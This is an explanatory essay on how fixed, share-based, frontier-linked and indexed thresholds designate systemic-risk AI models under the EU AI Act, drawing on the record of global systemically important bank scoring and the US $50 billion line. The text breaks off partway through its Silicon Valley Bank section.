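# Fixed and relative thresholds for designating systemic-risk AI models over time

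## What a designation threshold is, in banking and in AI law

A designation threshold is a cutoff, usually a number, that regulators use to decide which few members of an industry carry extra legal duties. Bank regulators have used one since 2011 to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose collapse would do damage around the world. The European Union has one for AI models in its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. A bank's designation depends on its share of worldwide banking activity, so the amount of activity needed to qualify rises and falls with the industry's total. The AI Act's threshold stays at 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) until someone changes it.

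### Why a few banks carry extra duties

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rulebook for bank capital, gives two main reasons for treating very large banks differently. The first is that when one fails, it harms the banks it owes money to and the businesses in other countries that rely on its payment services, while the people who took the risks do not bear that harm. The second is moral hazard. Lenders who expect a government rescue watch the bank less closely, so it takes more risk and is more likely to get into distress, with taxpayers liable for part of the bill.

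The Committee therefore measures how much harm a bank's failure would do and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. A regional lender may be much closer to collapse than JPMorgan Chase and still not be on the list.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, publishes the list every November. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, counted 29 banks on the latest one. Each must hold a surcharge, which is capital beyond what every bank needs. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators set the surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe government bond. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 1% surcharge must hold an extra $10 billion in capital.

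The surcharge rises in steps. The table in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new list, shows sixteen banks at 1%, seven at 1.5%, five at 2% and JPMorgan Chase at 2.5%. Regulators intentionally leave the top step, 3.5%, empty to discourage banks from growing into it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets the surcharge for American banks under its own rule.

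Higher capital requirements are the best-known consequence of designation. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) also requires G-SIBs to meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity. In practice, they issue bonds that the authorities can write down or turn into shares in a crisis, so that investors pay for a rescue before the state does. G-SIBs must also plan how the authorities could wind them up, and they face tougher supervision of their risk management and internal controls.

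### What designation brings for an AI model

The AI Act's counterpart to the G-SIB is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. That is part of the worry, because a flaw or dangerous ability in the model can spread to everything built on it. The legal definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale in this way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and also includes the risk of losing control of the model.

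Four duties follow from designation under the AI Act's *Article 55*:

- The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole EU.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
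- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These come on top of the paperwork that every general-purpose model needs, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Free and open-source models can be exempt from some of that paperwork, unless they count as systemic-risk models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Meeting the 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that evidence can overturn. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

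The position of the threshold matters more in AI law than in banking because the AI obligations are not graduated. A bank that only just qualifies as a G-SIB faces the lowest capital surcharge, and the surcharge rises with the bank's importance. Article 55 applies the same four categories of obligation to a model slightly above 10^25 operations as to one trained with a hundred times more, although the depth of testing and the safeguards can differ in practice.

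### Training compute, with an example

To train an AI model, a computer uses data to repeatedly adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

It is easy to confuse this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a useful conversion. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 would then take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand of these chips running for a year. (Real training runs need more, because chips do not reach their rated speed in practice.)

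OpenAI did not publish the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates put it above 10^25 FLOP, so the model would fall under the EU presumption. Heim and Koessler found that only one model on the EU market by July 2024, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above that threshold. They had to rely on estimates for GPT-4 and a few others.

These numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose starting at about 10^23 FLOP, so the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, higher. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

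The frontier means the most advanced models at a given date or, when measured by compute, the largest training run so far. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed it between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold was at the lower edge of the frontier. They also reported that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the compute at the frontier grows tenfold in about twenty months.

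Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger mainly because it is an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A developer has to plan a large run and pay for the hardware, so it knows the approximate figure before training starts, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Compute is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts it while using the same methods generally gets a weaker model.

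The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They want it used only as a first filter, with closer tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

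Sources also differ on which compute to count. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act, includes all compute used to improve the model before release, such as compute for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% in the models they knew of. That argument gets weaker if developers put more of their compute into the later stages.

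### How a line can stay or move

A fixed threshold is an absolute amount that stays the same until someone changes it. Examples include the height limit at a car park entrance, the EU rule that puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the 10^25 presumption.

A relative threshold depends on comparison with others. If a prize goes to the top tenth of a class, a pupil can improve every year and still miss it because the others improve too. The G-SIB list works this way, since a bank's score is its average share of a worldwide total across several kinds of activity. For AI, the most discussed version is a frontier-linked threshold. Heim and Koessler mention one set at a tenth of the compute of the highest-compute model at any given time. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and a new record of 10^28 would automatically raise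 it to 10^27.

An indexed threshold also changes automatically, but it follows a published formula, often one based on an outside statistic. Some pensions, for example, rise each year with consumer prices. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal, *GSIB-Regulatory Capital Rule*, would similarly adjust part of its bank scoring each year for inflation and real economic growth. An AI threshold could be indexed to the price of computing, for instance. Unlike a frontier-linked threshold, it would not jump because one company had finished an enormous training run.

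The remaining option is revision by decision, in which the threshold is fixed but a named authority can reset it. The AI Act takes this route through delegated acts, which let the Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. Unlike an indexed threshold, which adjusts automatically, a threshold that needs a decision stays where it is if the authority is busy, divided or unsure.

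### Two kinds of efficiency

Article 51 of the AI Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to revise the threshold, but the two have quite different effects on a fixed threshold.

Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a given amount of money or energy provides. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for operations per dollar on AI chips. On that trend, a $7 million training run would cost about $3.5 million two years later and less than $2 million after four. Lower costs don't change what 10^25 FLOP can do, but they let more companies afford it, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Bigger budgets have the same effect. They seem to account for most of the growth in training compute, since training compute grows fourfold a year and a doubling every 2.1 years is growth of only about 40% a year.

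Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given number of operations yields. Suppose a worrying ability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to produce this year, and better training methods then cut that to a quarter. A later model with the same ability would need only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold could rise as richer developers use the compute they save for still larger runs. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while also missing dangerous ones.

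Heim and Koessler see some case for raising the threshold as hardware improves and lowering it as algorithms improve, but they have reservations about both. Cheaper hardware, they argue, gives no reason to think that a model at 10^25 FLOP has become safer. Raising the threshold for that reason spares smaller developers and regulators some work but means accepting more risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering models with the same capabilities. But they also make those capabilities available to start-ups and universities, so a lower threshold could put heavy duties on many small organisations. Article 51 does not specify which of these concerns should take priority.

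### Dangerous in itself, or most advanced at the time?

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 was among the largest in the world. If it could help an amateur build a biological weapon when it was released, it still could a few years later, even if the largest models by then were trained with a hundred times more compute. On this view, a model's danger does not depend on how it compares with other models, so the growing number of models above the threshold is no reason to raise it.

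There are also good reasons to raise a threshold over time. Regulators scrutinize the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do. After a few years of use and testing, a model is much better understood, and society may have adapted to it, for example by fixing the software flaws it could find. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold based on precaution to rise as this knowledge improves, but they add that it may have to stay the same or fall if attackers adapt faster than defenders.

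For banks, the two views are nearly the same. In the Basel Committee's reasoning, a bank's failure does more damage when the bank accounts for a larger share of global activity, because others then find it harder to take over its work. So a bank that doubles in size while the whole system doubles is not obviously more dangerous. It is much less clear that an AI model becomes safer when its share of the world's computing shrinks.

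The AI Act contains both ideas. Its threshold is an absolute number, and its definition of systemic risk refers to harms such as those to health and security. But the same definition limits systemic risk to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because legislators who had a particular date in mind would have named it. The Commission's procedure supports this reading, since a provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. A model could in principle leave the category this way without becoming safer. Much of the dispute over moving the threshold is therefore about whether it is meant to cover models that are dangerous in themselves or those that are the most advanced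 at the time.

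## How fixed, relative and indexed thresholds behave when everything grows

Each kind of threshold can be written as a short inequality, and much of its behaviour over time follows from that inequality alone. In these inequalities, x is the size of one member of the industry, such as a bank's assets or a model's training compute. T is an amount set by law, s is a minimum share, and t is the number of years since the law took effect.

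| Rule | Regulators designate a member when | If every member grows k-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | x > T | More members qualify |
| Share-based | x ÷ (sum of all x) > s | Nothing changes |
| Frontier-linked | x > (largest x) ÷ 10 | Nothing changes |
| Top N | x is among the N largest | Nothing changes |
| Indexed | x > T × (1 + r)^t | Nothing changes, but only if k = (1 + r)^t |

Multiplying every x by k doesn't change any model's share, because k multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. It also cancels from the frontier-linked rule, and ranks stay the same. Under the fixed rule, k does not cancel. The condition kx > T is the same as x > T ÷ k, so growth across the industry has the same effect as dividing the threshold by k. If lawmakers leave a fixed threshold unchanged while every x doubles, the effect is the same as halving the threshold.

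### A bank that grows with all the others

The Federal Reserve scores American banks by two methods, one relative and one mostly fixed. Method 1 divides each of a bank's figures by that year's world total and multiplies the result by 10,000 to give a score in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 2% of the total on every measure scores 200. Method 2 mostly replaces the yearly totals with fixed coefficients, which are based on average world totals for 2012 and 2013, according to the Federal Reserve's final rule in the Federal Register (2015). It therefore mostly compares a bank's current figures with world totals from those two years.

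Suppose the world total is $100 trillion and one bank has $2 trillion of it. The bank scores 200 whether its amount is divided by the current world total or by a fixed $100 trillion. If every bank then grows by half, the bank has $3 trillion out of $150 trillion. Its share is still 2%, so its score under the current total stays at 200, but its score under the fixed total rises to 300. On the Federal Reserve's scale, a score of 200 means a surcharge of 1% and a score of 300 means 1.5%, so the fixed total would require the bank to hold more capital even though its size relative to other banks is the same.

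*The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by the Financial Services Forum, the trade body of the largest US banks, does this calculation with real totals. If a bank's global share stays constant, its size score rises by 29% under method 2 and not at all under method 1. The Forum's interest in lower surcharges doesn't weaken this arithmetic, which follows from the definitions. That interest matters more when the Forum concludes that the higher score penalises banks unfairly, because that conclusion needs an argument about risk.

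Several banks and other commenters on the 2015 rule also complained that if all banks cut back a risky activity by the same percentage, no bank's share score would fall. The Federal Reserve kept shares for deciding which banks are G-SIBs, because general economic growth affects shares less. It chose fixed coefficients for method 2 partly so that a bank could predict its score and lower it by its own actions, whatever other banks did.

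However, predictability also makes a fixed threshold easier to avoid. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which translates bank rules into rules for AI developers, warns that fixed thresholds encourage strategic behaviour around them. A developer who knows that next year's threshold will be 10^25 FLOP can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a frontier-linked threshold, it would have to guess how large its rivals' runs will be.

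### A toy example with AI models

In an imaginary AI industry, developers release 15 models a year that use between a tenth and all of the compute of the largest training run, another 15 that use between a hundredth and a tenth, and so on. The largest run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year and grows 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported for real models. The fixed threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

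The number of new models above any threshold in a given year is then

15 × log10(largest run ÷ threshold),

where the logarithm counts the orders of magnitude between the two. In the first year the ratio is 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives about 10 models. Each year of growth adds another 0.65 orders of magnitude and so about 10 more models.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | A tenth of the largest run | New models above that |
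|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 10 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 20 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 30 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 4 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 40 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 15 |

After four years, the fixed threshold has covered about 100 models and the frontier-linked one 60. The practical difference is larger because older models can fall below a moving threshold. A first-year model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the frontier-linked threshold for two years and below it in the third. If the duties end at that point, they apply to about 20 models at any time, 15 from the current year and roughly five from the year before. Under the fixed threshold, models stay covered unless their developers withdraw them, and the total would reach around 360 after another four years.

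A single increase in the fixed threshold doesn't help for long. Raising it to 10^26 would lower each year's count by 15 models once the frontier is past 10^26, but growth would bring the count back up by 15 in about a year and a half.

The count in the last column stays at 15 partly because of the assumption that models stay evenly spread out. A frontier-linked threshold holds the distance to the frontier constant, so the count rises if more developers have models within that distance. A share-based rule, by contrast, caps the count. The G-SIB cutoff is a score of 130, or 1.3% of the total, so at most 76 banks can reach it.

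Only a top-N rule fixes the number designated, but it ignores the gaps between scores. When the Federal Reserve scored American banks for the 2015 rule, the eighth-highest score was 146 and the ninth was 51. A top-ten rule would have added two banks that the Federal Reserve considered much closer to firms that authorities had already wound up in an orderly way than to the largest banks. A top-five rule would have left out three banks that scored at least 146.

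### How one member's growth affects the others

Shares always add up to 100%, so when one member's share falls, the combined share of the rest rises. For example, a bank with 1.25% of the world total would score 125 and stay off the G-SIB list. If a much larger rival with 10% then closed half of its business, and nobody took that business over, the world total would fall by 5%. The smaller bank would now have 1.25 out of 95, which would raise its score to 132 and make it a G-SIB even though it hadn't grown.

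The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that the average score of G-SIBs has declined since 2013, while that of other large banks has increased. Most of the G-SIB indicators grew considerably in money terms over the same period, so the average fell only because the largest banks grew more slowly than the rest.

The most serious weakness of relative rules as a measure of danger is that shares and ranks don't change if every bank becomes more fragile at the same time, or every new AI model becomes better at finding software flaws. Bank regulators deal with this through a separate capital buffer for all banks, which they can raise when lending has grown unusually fast compared with the economy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes an equivalent for AI called the Capability Surge Index. It would track how fast a combined measure for all the designated labs is rising, along with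 benchmark trends and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could still decide how strict to be. The index would add an absolute measurement alongside the relative threshold without fixing the threshold's weakness.

Another problem with a frontier-linked threshold is that it depends on a single training run. In the first year of the toy example, the largest run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 5 × 10^24. Suppose one company then finishes a run of 5 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^25, and all fifteen models that were above the old threshold lose their designation, although none of them has changed. Some of them may belong to the company that finished the new run, which would then owe the extra duties only for its newest model.

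A share-based rule reduces this effect. All the runs in the toy example's first year add up to about 6.5 times the largest one, so a tenth of the largest is about 1.5% of the total. A threshold of 1.5% of the total would have risen about 2.5-fold with the giant run instead of tenfold, and about nine of the fifteen models would have stayed above it.

A threshold set as a share of the total requires every developer's figure, while a fixed rule requires only the developer's own and a frontier-linked rule also requires the figure for the largest run. Banks report their figures to supervisors on standard forms, but the Federal Register records that inspections still forced some of them to resubmit data and changed the published totals. Most AI companies don't publish their training compute.

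### What an index has to match

An indexed threshold avoids the single-run problem, but it works only if the index grows at the same rate as what it is meant to track. In the toy example, the number of new models above an indexed threshold changes each year by 15 × log10(growth of the frontier ÷ growth of the index), which is zero only when the two rates are equal.

The law could tie the threshold to the number of operations a dollar buys, which doubles about every 2.1 years on the trend that Heim and Koessler cite. Each year, the threshold would rise by 39% while the frontier grew 4.5-fold. In the fourth year, 33 new models would exceed the threshold, compared with 40 if it had stayed fixed, which is too small a difference to justify indexing.

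Suppose the law instead required the threshold to rise 4.5-fold each year, and growth in the compute used for the largest training runs then slowed to a doubling each year. The number of new models above the threshold would fall from 10 to 5 in the second year. In the third year the threshold would reach 2.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the largest run at 2 × 10^26, and no new model would qualify.

The same difficulty comes up with banks at much lower growth rates. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), its proposal for indexing method 2, would shrink the coefficients in line with nominal US GDP, which has the same effect as raising a threshold. A bank that grows as fast as nominal GDP would keep the same score. The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on using consumer prices instead, and pointed out that scores would then creep up because nominal GDP usually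 grows faster than prices. If nominal GDP grew 5% a year and prices 2.5%, the score of a bank that kept pace with GDP would rise from 200 to about 254 in ten years, enough to move it up a surcharge band.

Indexing can also tighten requirements at a bad time. In 2015 the Federal Reserve rejected automatic adjustment partly because a fall in GDP would raise the coefficients, so banks would need more capital just when the economy needs them to lend. It also doubted that a simple formula could remove background growth from a dozen indicators that each behave differently. The 2026 proposal addresses the first concern by using a three-year average of GDP growth and making no adjustment when that average is negative. It doesn't really resolve the second concern, since it would still apply one growth rate to every indicator.

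### Two aims that need opposite movements

A regulator might care more about what the covered models can do than how many there are, in which case the threshold has to fall over time rather than rise.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model that shows why. A model's performance p depends on its compute budget b through a function f, which stands for the quality of the available algorithms:

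p = f(b).

More compute gives better performance, and each year f improves, so the same b gives a higher p. Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that reaches some worrying level of performance, and this year that takes 10^25 FLOP. Next year 10^25 FLOP will do better than the worrying level, which means that some smaller budget will be enough to reach it. The threshold must therefore come down. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, so that 1/a of the compute does the same job, the threshold after t years should be

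10^25 ÷ a^t.

Hardware doesn't appear in this formula because b is measured in operations, whatever they cost. Hardware would matter for a threshold in dollars. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so a spending threshold for that level of performance would have had to fall by more than 99% in four years.

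*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of a from 3 to 60. Even at 3, a threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years, close to the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A threshold that also started at 10^25 but kept the same ratio to the toy frontier would have risen to 4.1 × 10^27, about 33,000 times as high.

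Some proposals would raise a compute threshold over time, and others would lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that is "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes thresholds that can trigger a pause in development. It warns that better algorithms may soon make any fixed number outdated, and would use capability tests to recalibrate it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests an indexed threshold that shrinks by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, and compares this to adjusting sums of money in US law for inflation.

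A fixed threshold serves neither aim. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), a training run of 10^25 FLOP four years from now would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP today, while the number of models above the threshold would keep growing. A frontier-linked threshold limits that number by exempting increasingly capable models. In the toy example, the training compute of the largest exempt model grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, so the model's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

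Regulators can't keep lowering the threshold forever, even if doing so puts no burden on small developers. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute rules will become unworkable at some point. This could happen, for example, if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The same capability may also become less risky over time as society adapts to it. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. That limit fails if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, because the threshold would then have to fall faster than algorithms improve.

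A threshold could also depend on which models have been shown to be safe. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers covering only models that are likely to outperform the most capable of these. The threshold would then rise whenever tests showed a more capable model to be safe, but not because of growth alone. However, a new model with a better algorithm or better data can be more dangerous than a safe one even if it uses less compute.

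We can't tell from this arithmetic which aim is right. The Federal Reserve can index its scores to the economy because it regards systemic risk as "inherently a relative concept", which is a reasonable assumption for banks. For AI models, based on the argument of Pilz and colleagues, each aim seems to fit a different stage of the same process. The developers with the most compute usually reach a dangerous capability first, and a threshold that follows the frontier will cover them when they do. As algorithms and hardware improve, smaller developers can reach the same capability, and only a falling threshold would cover them too. A rising threshold may be enough if the leading developers find the danger early and governments have time to build defences, but it won't be if the capability spreads before those defences are ready.

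## The record in banking: shares of a global total against fixed dollar amounts

Two thresholds adopted after the 2008 financial crisis show how such rules work in practice. The Basel Committee scores banks by their shares of a worldwide total, and this method has put between 28 and 30 banks on the list every year since 2011. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed in response to the crisis, set a fixed threshold of $50 billion in assets in 2010. That threshold did not rise automatically with the economy, and Congress raised it fivefold in 2018. Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown quickly under the lighter rules, collapsed.

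### A Basel score, step by step

The Committee's sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, loans, investments and commitments to lend), any others on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 figures. The Committee converts each figure into euros and scores it as a share of the sample total, in basis points.

If a bank has exposures of €1.8 trillion in a year when the sample total is €90 trillion, its share is 2% and it scores 200 for size. The other 12 indicators work the same way. The Committee sorts all 13 into five categories, each worth a fifth of the final score.

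| Category | The imaginary bank's indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners 200, debts to foreigners 150 | 175 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to financial firms 150, borrowing from them 180, securities issued 120 | 150 |
| Substitutability | Payments 120, assets held in custody 60, underwriting 200 and trading volume 100 (the last two at half weight) | 110 |
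| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 100, hard-to-value assets 80, securities held for trading or sale 90 | 90 |

The final score is (200 + 175 + 150 + 110 + 90) ÷ 5 = 145. The cutoff is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB with a 1% surcharge. To get off the list, it would have to lose more than 75 points in total across the five categories, either by giving up nearly all the business behind its complexity score or by making smaller cuts in several categories.

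Because size is only a fifth of the score, some fairly small banks qualify. State Street, a Boston bank that looks after securities for investment funds, has a much smaller balance sheet than many banks that have never been on the list, but it holds a large share of the world's custody business. In 2013 the Committee decided that the substitutability category was affecting such banks more than intended, and capped the category at 500 points.

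In 2011 the Committee justified using shares by arguing that a very large bank is hard to replace. It also preferred simple indicators to statistical models of how one bank's failure spreads to others, because it considered the models less robust. A bank can't calculate its own share without knowing other banks' figures, so in its 2013 revision the Committee agreed to publish the totals. The Basel Committee (2025) released them again with that year's list, along with each bank's figures. In 2018 the Committee confirmed the basic structure, on the grounds that the framework was making G-SIBs hold more capital and giving them a reason to become less systemically important.

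The Committee also planned to review the indicators, the cutoff and the sample every three years. The 2018 review added trading volume as an indicator and included banks' insurance subsidiaries in the figures. In 2021 the Committee replaced the three-year cycle with continuous monitoring. A share-based score adjusts for growth automatically, but it doesn't show whether regulators are measuring the wrong activities, so someone still has to revise it.

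### The lists from 2011 to 2026

The table shows how the Financial Stability Board's list has changed since the first one.

| List | G-SIBs | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 29 | (first list) | |
| 2012 | 28 | BBVA, Standard Chartered | Commerzbank, Dexia, Lloyds |
| 2013 | 29 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | |
| 2014 | 30 | Agricultural Bank of China | |
| 2015 | 30 | China Construction Bank | BBVA |
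| 2016 | 30 | | |
| 2017 | 30 | Royal Bank of Canada | Groupe BPCE |
| 2018 | 29 | Groupe BPCE | Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland |
| 2019 | 30 | Toronto Dominion | |
| 2020–2022 | 30 each year | | |
| 2023 | 29 | Bank of Communications | Credit Suisse, UniCredit |
| 2024–2026 | 29 each year | | |

The list's membership has changed more than its length. Of the first 29 banks, 22 are on the 2026 list. China had one bank on the first list and now has five. In 2025, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China became the first Chinese bank to reach the 2% surcharge, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business-news report. A share-based measure should produce this pattern when one country's banks grow faster than those of other countries.

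Changes within the list are also small from year to year. In 2026 only two banks changed surcharge bands. BNP Paribas went up to 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG went down to 1%. BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement. MUFG's reduction can apply immediately unless the national authority delays it, as Portfolio explains.

It is hard to say how much of this stability comes from using shares. The Committee chose the original cutoff after looking at how the banks' scores were spread, and national supervisors added two of the first 29 banks by judgement. International banking has also had few newcomers since 2011, so several other kinds of threshold might have produced a fairly steady list too.

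A steady list also doesn't prove that the right banks are on it. Credit Suisse was on every list from 2011 to 2022, by the end in the lowest surcharge band. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had to arrange an emergency takeover by UBS. The score had correctly identified Credit Suisse as a bank whose failure would be dangerous, but the extra capital and supervision that came with designation didn't keep it out of trouble. Designation can also miss a bank that turns out to matter, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank that same month.

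### Score changes that a bank did not cause

Exchange rates can change a bank's score. Suppose half of the sample's business is in dollars, and a bank that operates only in dollars scores 125. If the dollar rises 10% against every other currency, the bank's figures rise by 10% in euros, but the sample total rises by only 5%. The bank's new score is 125 × 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 131, so it becomes a G-SIB even though its lending has not grown.

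A bank's score also depends on which other banks are in the sample. If ten new banks each add 0.2% to the old total, every other bank's score falls by about 2%. Scores also change when rivals grow or shrink.

The rules for counting can change as well. Eurozone banks argued that lending between countries in the European Banking Union, which share a supervisor, should not count as fully cross-border. In 2022 the Committee agreed to calculate a second set of scores for these banks, which gives them two-thirds of the reduction they would get if such lending counted as domestic. The second scores can lower a bank's surcharge but can't remove the bank from the list. This exception was negotiated, which shows that politics can still affect a formula based on shares.

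These effects seem to be minor in most years. Portfolio and 第一财经 both reported that the Financial Stability Board attributed the 2026 score changes largely to changes in the banks' own activities, with complexity having the strongest effect. This suggests that a bank has considerable control over its own score, though currency movements and other outside factors may still have contributed to the changes.

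Banks can also lower their scores without becoming less important. The Committee has relied mostly on year-end figures, so a bank can shrink some of its trading in December and rebuild it in January. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Changes in the world total make the cutoff harder to predict, but they are slow enough that a bank near the cutoff still knows roughly how close it is.

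### The $50 billion line and its replacement

The Dodd-Frank Act put tougher rules on every bank holding company (the parent company of a banking group) with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules required annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve calculates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. They also required each company to plan for how it would be wound up if it failed, and to hold enough liquidity (cash and easily sold assets) to pay customers who want their money back.

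The number of banks over the threshold rose fairly slowly. The Federal Reserve's stress tests covered 30 companies in 2014 and 35 in 2018, and part of the increase came from foreign banks that had to reorganise their American businesses into holding companies. Bank assets were growing by a few percent a year. The main complaint was that the threshold put regional lenders with fairly simple businesses in the same legal category as JPMorgan Chase, although the strictest requirements applied only to the largest banks.

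Barney Frank, the congressman whose name is on the Act, later said that the $50 billion threshold had been too low and that Congress should have indexed it. His view carries weight because he was criticizing his own law, but he joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015, and Signature was one of the banks that benefited from a higher threshold.

Congress could have indexed the $50 billion line, as it did several other amounts in the same Act. For example, the dollar amounts in the rules on how quickly banks must make money from deposited checks available rise every five years with consumer prices, according to the Federal Reserve and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2024). The Act also let the Federal Reserve raise the $50 billion line for some of the requirements if a council of regulators recommended it, but the line was still at $50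 billion when Congress itself raised it.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets were immediately exempt from the tougher rules. The Federal Reserve could decide which of them to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

Indexing the threshold would have produced a much smaller increase. Consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, which would have raised the $50 billion threshold to about $58 billion. Nominal GDP rose by about 37%, which would have raised it to just under $70 billion. Growth in nominal GDP therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the increase Congress made. The rest came from a change in policy about which banks needed close attention.

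That makes the episode weaker evidence for indexing. Perhaps an index would have removed the least controversial argument for reopening the law, and Congress would then have left the rest alone. But some banks would still have wanted a threshold of $250 billion, and we can't tell from a single case whether Congress would have agreed to it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, $116 billion a year later and more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

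SVB was in the range where the Federal Reserve had discretion, which it had used in 2019 to apply lighter rules. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published its review of the failure in April 2023. The review put most of the blame on the bank's managers and on supervisors who were slow to act, but it also blamed the 2019 rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision. It estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. SVB's first full stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024.

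There are good reasons to doubt that the older rules would have saved it:

- Most of SVB's losses were on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured. Even the strictest capital rules did not require a bank to count a fall in the market price of those bonds.
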